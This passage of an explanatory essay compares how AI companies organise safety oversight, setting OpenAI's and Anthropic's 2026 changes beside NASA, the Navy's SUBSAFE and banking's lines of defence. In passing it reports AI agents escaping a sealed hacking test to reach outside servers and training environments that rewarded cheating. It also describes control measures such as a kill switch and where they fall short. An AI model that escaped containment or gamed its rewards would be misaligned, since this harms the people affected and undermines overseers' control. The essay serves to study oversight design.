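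OpenAI's statement also called Jain head of safety, without the word "interim". If the July reporting line still holds, Jain reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. A dispute between a safety lead and a research lead would then reach Glaese quickly, and she would understand both sides, but she would also have a research programme to deliver. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can add a second opinion on safeguards, though its role is advisory.

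Dividing the work by subject lets one person or team handle both outputs and actions. Someone responsible for cyber risk can ask whether a model declines to write an exploit, whether a classifier catches it, and whether a sandbox contains it. But an agent that emails the wrong patient records or deletes a customer's database has no obvious place among the three subjects. The message board in the package store might have fallen under cybersecurity, but only after someone recognised it as more than cheating.

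### What changed at OpenAI afterwards

On the day of the denial, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes changes that matter more for stopping work than the reporting lines do. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also halted research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, and examined each one before letting it resume.

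OpenAI also estimates in the post that monitoring agents adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A joint head of research and safety can approve that expense without negotiating with another department, but also has the most to gain from cutting it, because the freed computing could be used for more experiments.

The 30-minute alert rule requires staff in the safety, security and research teams to act without waiting for Jain or Glaese. OpenAI doesn't say what happens if two of the teams consider an alert false and the third does not.

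OpenAI has since built a central switch as well. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room fails, which is a sensible default because an agent can't escape the switch by breaking it. But the alert rule allows about an hour before anyone has to decide, so the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total delay. A faster switch would also have made no difference on 27 June, because responders let the test run.

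A former OpenAI employee thinks the remaining problem is cultural rather than structural. David Robinson resigned after three and a half years at the company, where he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

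Robinson's work gave him a good view of how launches affected safety staff, but he is one person, and his essay can't show how OpenAI would have behaved if it had been organised differently. If he is right, the merger with research could even increase the pressure on safety staff, because it brings them closer to the people with the deadlines. But a separate department would have faced the same pressure if its head had to approve every launch on schedule.

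### Anthropic moves people to security

In April 2026, Anthropic reassigned staff without, as far as the public record shows, changing its reporting lines. Its security team had decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and it directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

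Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The criteria seem the most useful part of the design, because a manager eager to ship a feature could not simply declare the emergency over. Lasting changes from the effort include giving fewer people and programs standing access to model weights or customer data, and blocking outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default.

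Most of this work came before Anthropic discovered the July intrusions, and it did not cover the outside tests in which they happened. Extra engineers can close known gaps quickly, but only after someone has listed them. Anthropic has not published the exit criteria, so it is only a guess that no team had listed a supplier's test environment. Its account also does not show who now maintains the new controls, or whether security has enough permanent staff to do it.

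Anthropic also used an arrangement closer to the fourth that spring. Its teams were producing training environments (the tasks on which models practise) faster than its systems could check them, and some environments rewarded cheating, so Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month. The people who had built the environments tested and repaired them, while separate quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the checking system. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training.

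The review flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, which is a good argument for letting a checker keep work out of production. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the July intrusions. If so, a mistake in checking training tasks caused a problem for the people who run sandboxes, who may not have known the environments existed.

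### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA has more experience with these trade-offs than any AI company. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August that NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they checked. The safety staff had attended meetings about the foam without pressing for a closer look at the damage.

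The foam strike also involved two offices, one that managed the tank and another that managed the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. NASA's integration office handled problems between the parts, but it covered every part except the orbiter. The Board recommended including the orbiter, and the same lesson applies to a company whose integration tests cover the model's written answers but not its actions.

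Its best-known recommendation was an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The power to define an anomaly matters because shuttle managers had come to treat falling foam as a maintenance problem.

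NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer in 2005, with named specialists responsible for particular technical areas. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, the agency soon replaced it with a system that worked through the directors of NASA's regional centres, with separate lines for engineering and safety. Staff in those lines could still take an objection to someone above the programme manager. The new system was less independent than the Board's proposal, since the directors also had programmes to support, but it kept the specialists closer to the hardware.

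It faced a serious test in June 2006. At the readiness review for the shuttle Discovery, the chief engineer and the head of safety opposed launching because foam might again break off the tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

This was a clear improvement on 2003, when the engineers' concerns about Columbia did not reach the top of the agency. An independent authority made sure that the objection reached Griffin, but it could not make him accept it. Griffin, who made the decision, was also responsible for NASA's schedule, and the safe flight doesn't show who had judged the risk correctly.

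The US Navy, which the Board held up as an example, gives its technical authority more power. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme in which project managers may choose only from options that a separate technical authority has found acceptable. The Navy has not since lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea. That is the best record of any arrangement discussed here, though there is no comparison group. SUBSAFE also aims only to keep water out of the hull and make sure a submarine can surface. An authority for AI agents would have to judge many more kinds of failure, in systems that change every few months.

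### Three lines of defence

Banks usually combine several of these arrangements in the "three lines of defence". The first line is the staff who run the business, such as traders and lenders, and are responsible for the risks they take. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which sets limits and checks that the first line keeps to them. Internal auditors are the third line and report to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

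Schuett (2023) argued in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* that AI companies could use the three lines model to find gaps in their risk coverage. Researchers and product teams would be the first line, a central risk team would check their work, and internal auditors would check both. Each line has a different relationship to the launch, which helps keep the lines independent.

The three lines model is less helpful with the gap between outputs and actions. The people who train refusals and the people who maintain the sandbox would probably both be in the first line, because both operate safeguards. The model separates those who do the work from those who check it, but it doesn't ensure that two first-line teams talk to each other. Someone in the second line would have to test the combined system, because collecting the two teams' scores would not close the gap.

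British banks had adopted the three lines of defence model before the financial crisis. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards found that the model had blurred responsibility and given banks a false sense of security, and that risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people making money. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions*, added that second-line staff often lacked independence and expertise. They proposed treating supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line.

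A fourth line might help if its members had information and powers that the other three lacked. Otherwise it would repeat the danger of relying on a backup by adding another one. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which had promoted the original model, revised it in 2020, dropping "of defence" from the name and putting more emphasis on cooperation between the lines. The revision addresses some of the criticism, but there is still little direct evidence that banks with three clear lines fail less often than banks without them.

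### Tests, owners and drills

Three practices could help under any of these structures, and the evidence behind them differs a good deal.

**End-to-end tests score text and action together.** The tester sends a request to the complete product, with its tools, permission rules and reviewer switched on, and checks what happened. At the clinic, the tester must record in the same run whether the agent declined in words, whether it called the email tool, and whether any records reached the inbox.

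*Mind the GAP* and the matched tests by Gupta and colleagues are good evidence that end-to-end tests find failures that text scores miss, at least in the laboratory. Nobody has yet shown that companies that adopt them have fewer accidents, though it is hard to see how a team could fix these failures without measuring them.

Written contracts between teams need **a named owner for each assumption**, who is responsible for keeping it true. The owner of the claim that a sandbox is sealed, for example, would also need the authority to stop a test if the claim became doubtful. This is still mostly a proposal for AI companies.

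British banking offers some indirect evidence. In 2016, after the parliamentary commission's report, regulators began requiring banks to state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, most firms said the rules had improved behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that, so this is weak evidence. Some people signed the Nimrod's safety case without having read it, so naming someone helps only if that person has the time and access to check the claim.

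**Joint drills.** Safety, security and research staff would rehearse an incident together, such as an agent in a sealed hacking test reaching a stranger's server on a Saturday night. Observers would time how long the staff took to recognise the problem, find someone with the power to stop the run, cancel any stolen passwords and call the server's owner. They could also give each team one piece of the evidence and see whether anyone combined the pieces. The August accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic describe using models to attack the companies' own defences, which tests the software, but mention no joint exercises for staff.

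The best evidence for drills comes from medicine. Draycott and colleagues (2006), in *Does Training in Obstetric Emergencies Improve Neonatal Outcome?*, studied a hospital in Bristol where midwives and doctors began to practise birth emergencies together. The rate of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from 87 to 45 per 10,000. The study compared one hospital before and after the change, so something else may have helped. *THISTLE* (Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2020), a randomised trial of a version of the training in Scottish maternity units, found no overall effect.

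Drills therefore look promising but unproven, even in a field where the emergencies are well understood. They disrupt work much less than a two-week pause in training, and an AI company would learn something from the first one even if drills never reduced the number of incidents. For example, it might discover that nobody in the room knew who could stop the run, before an agent reached a real server.
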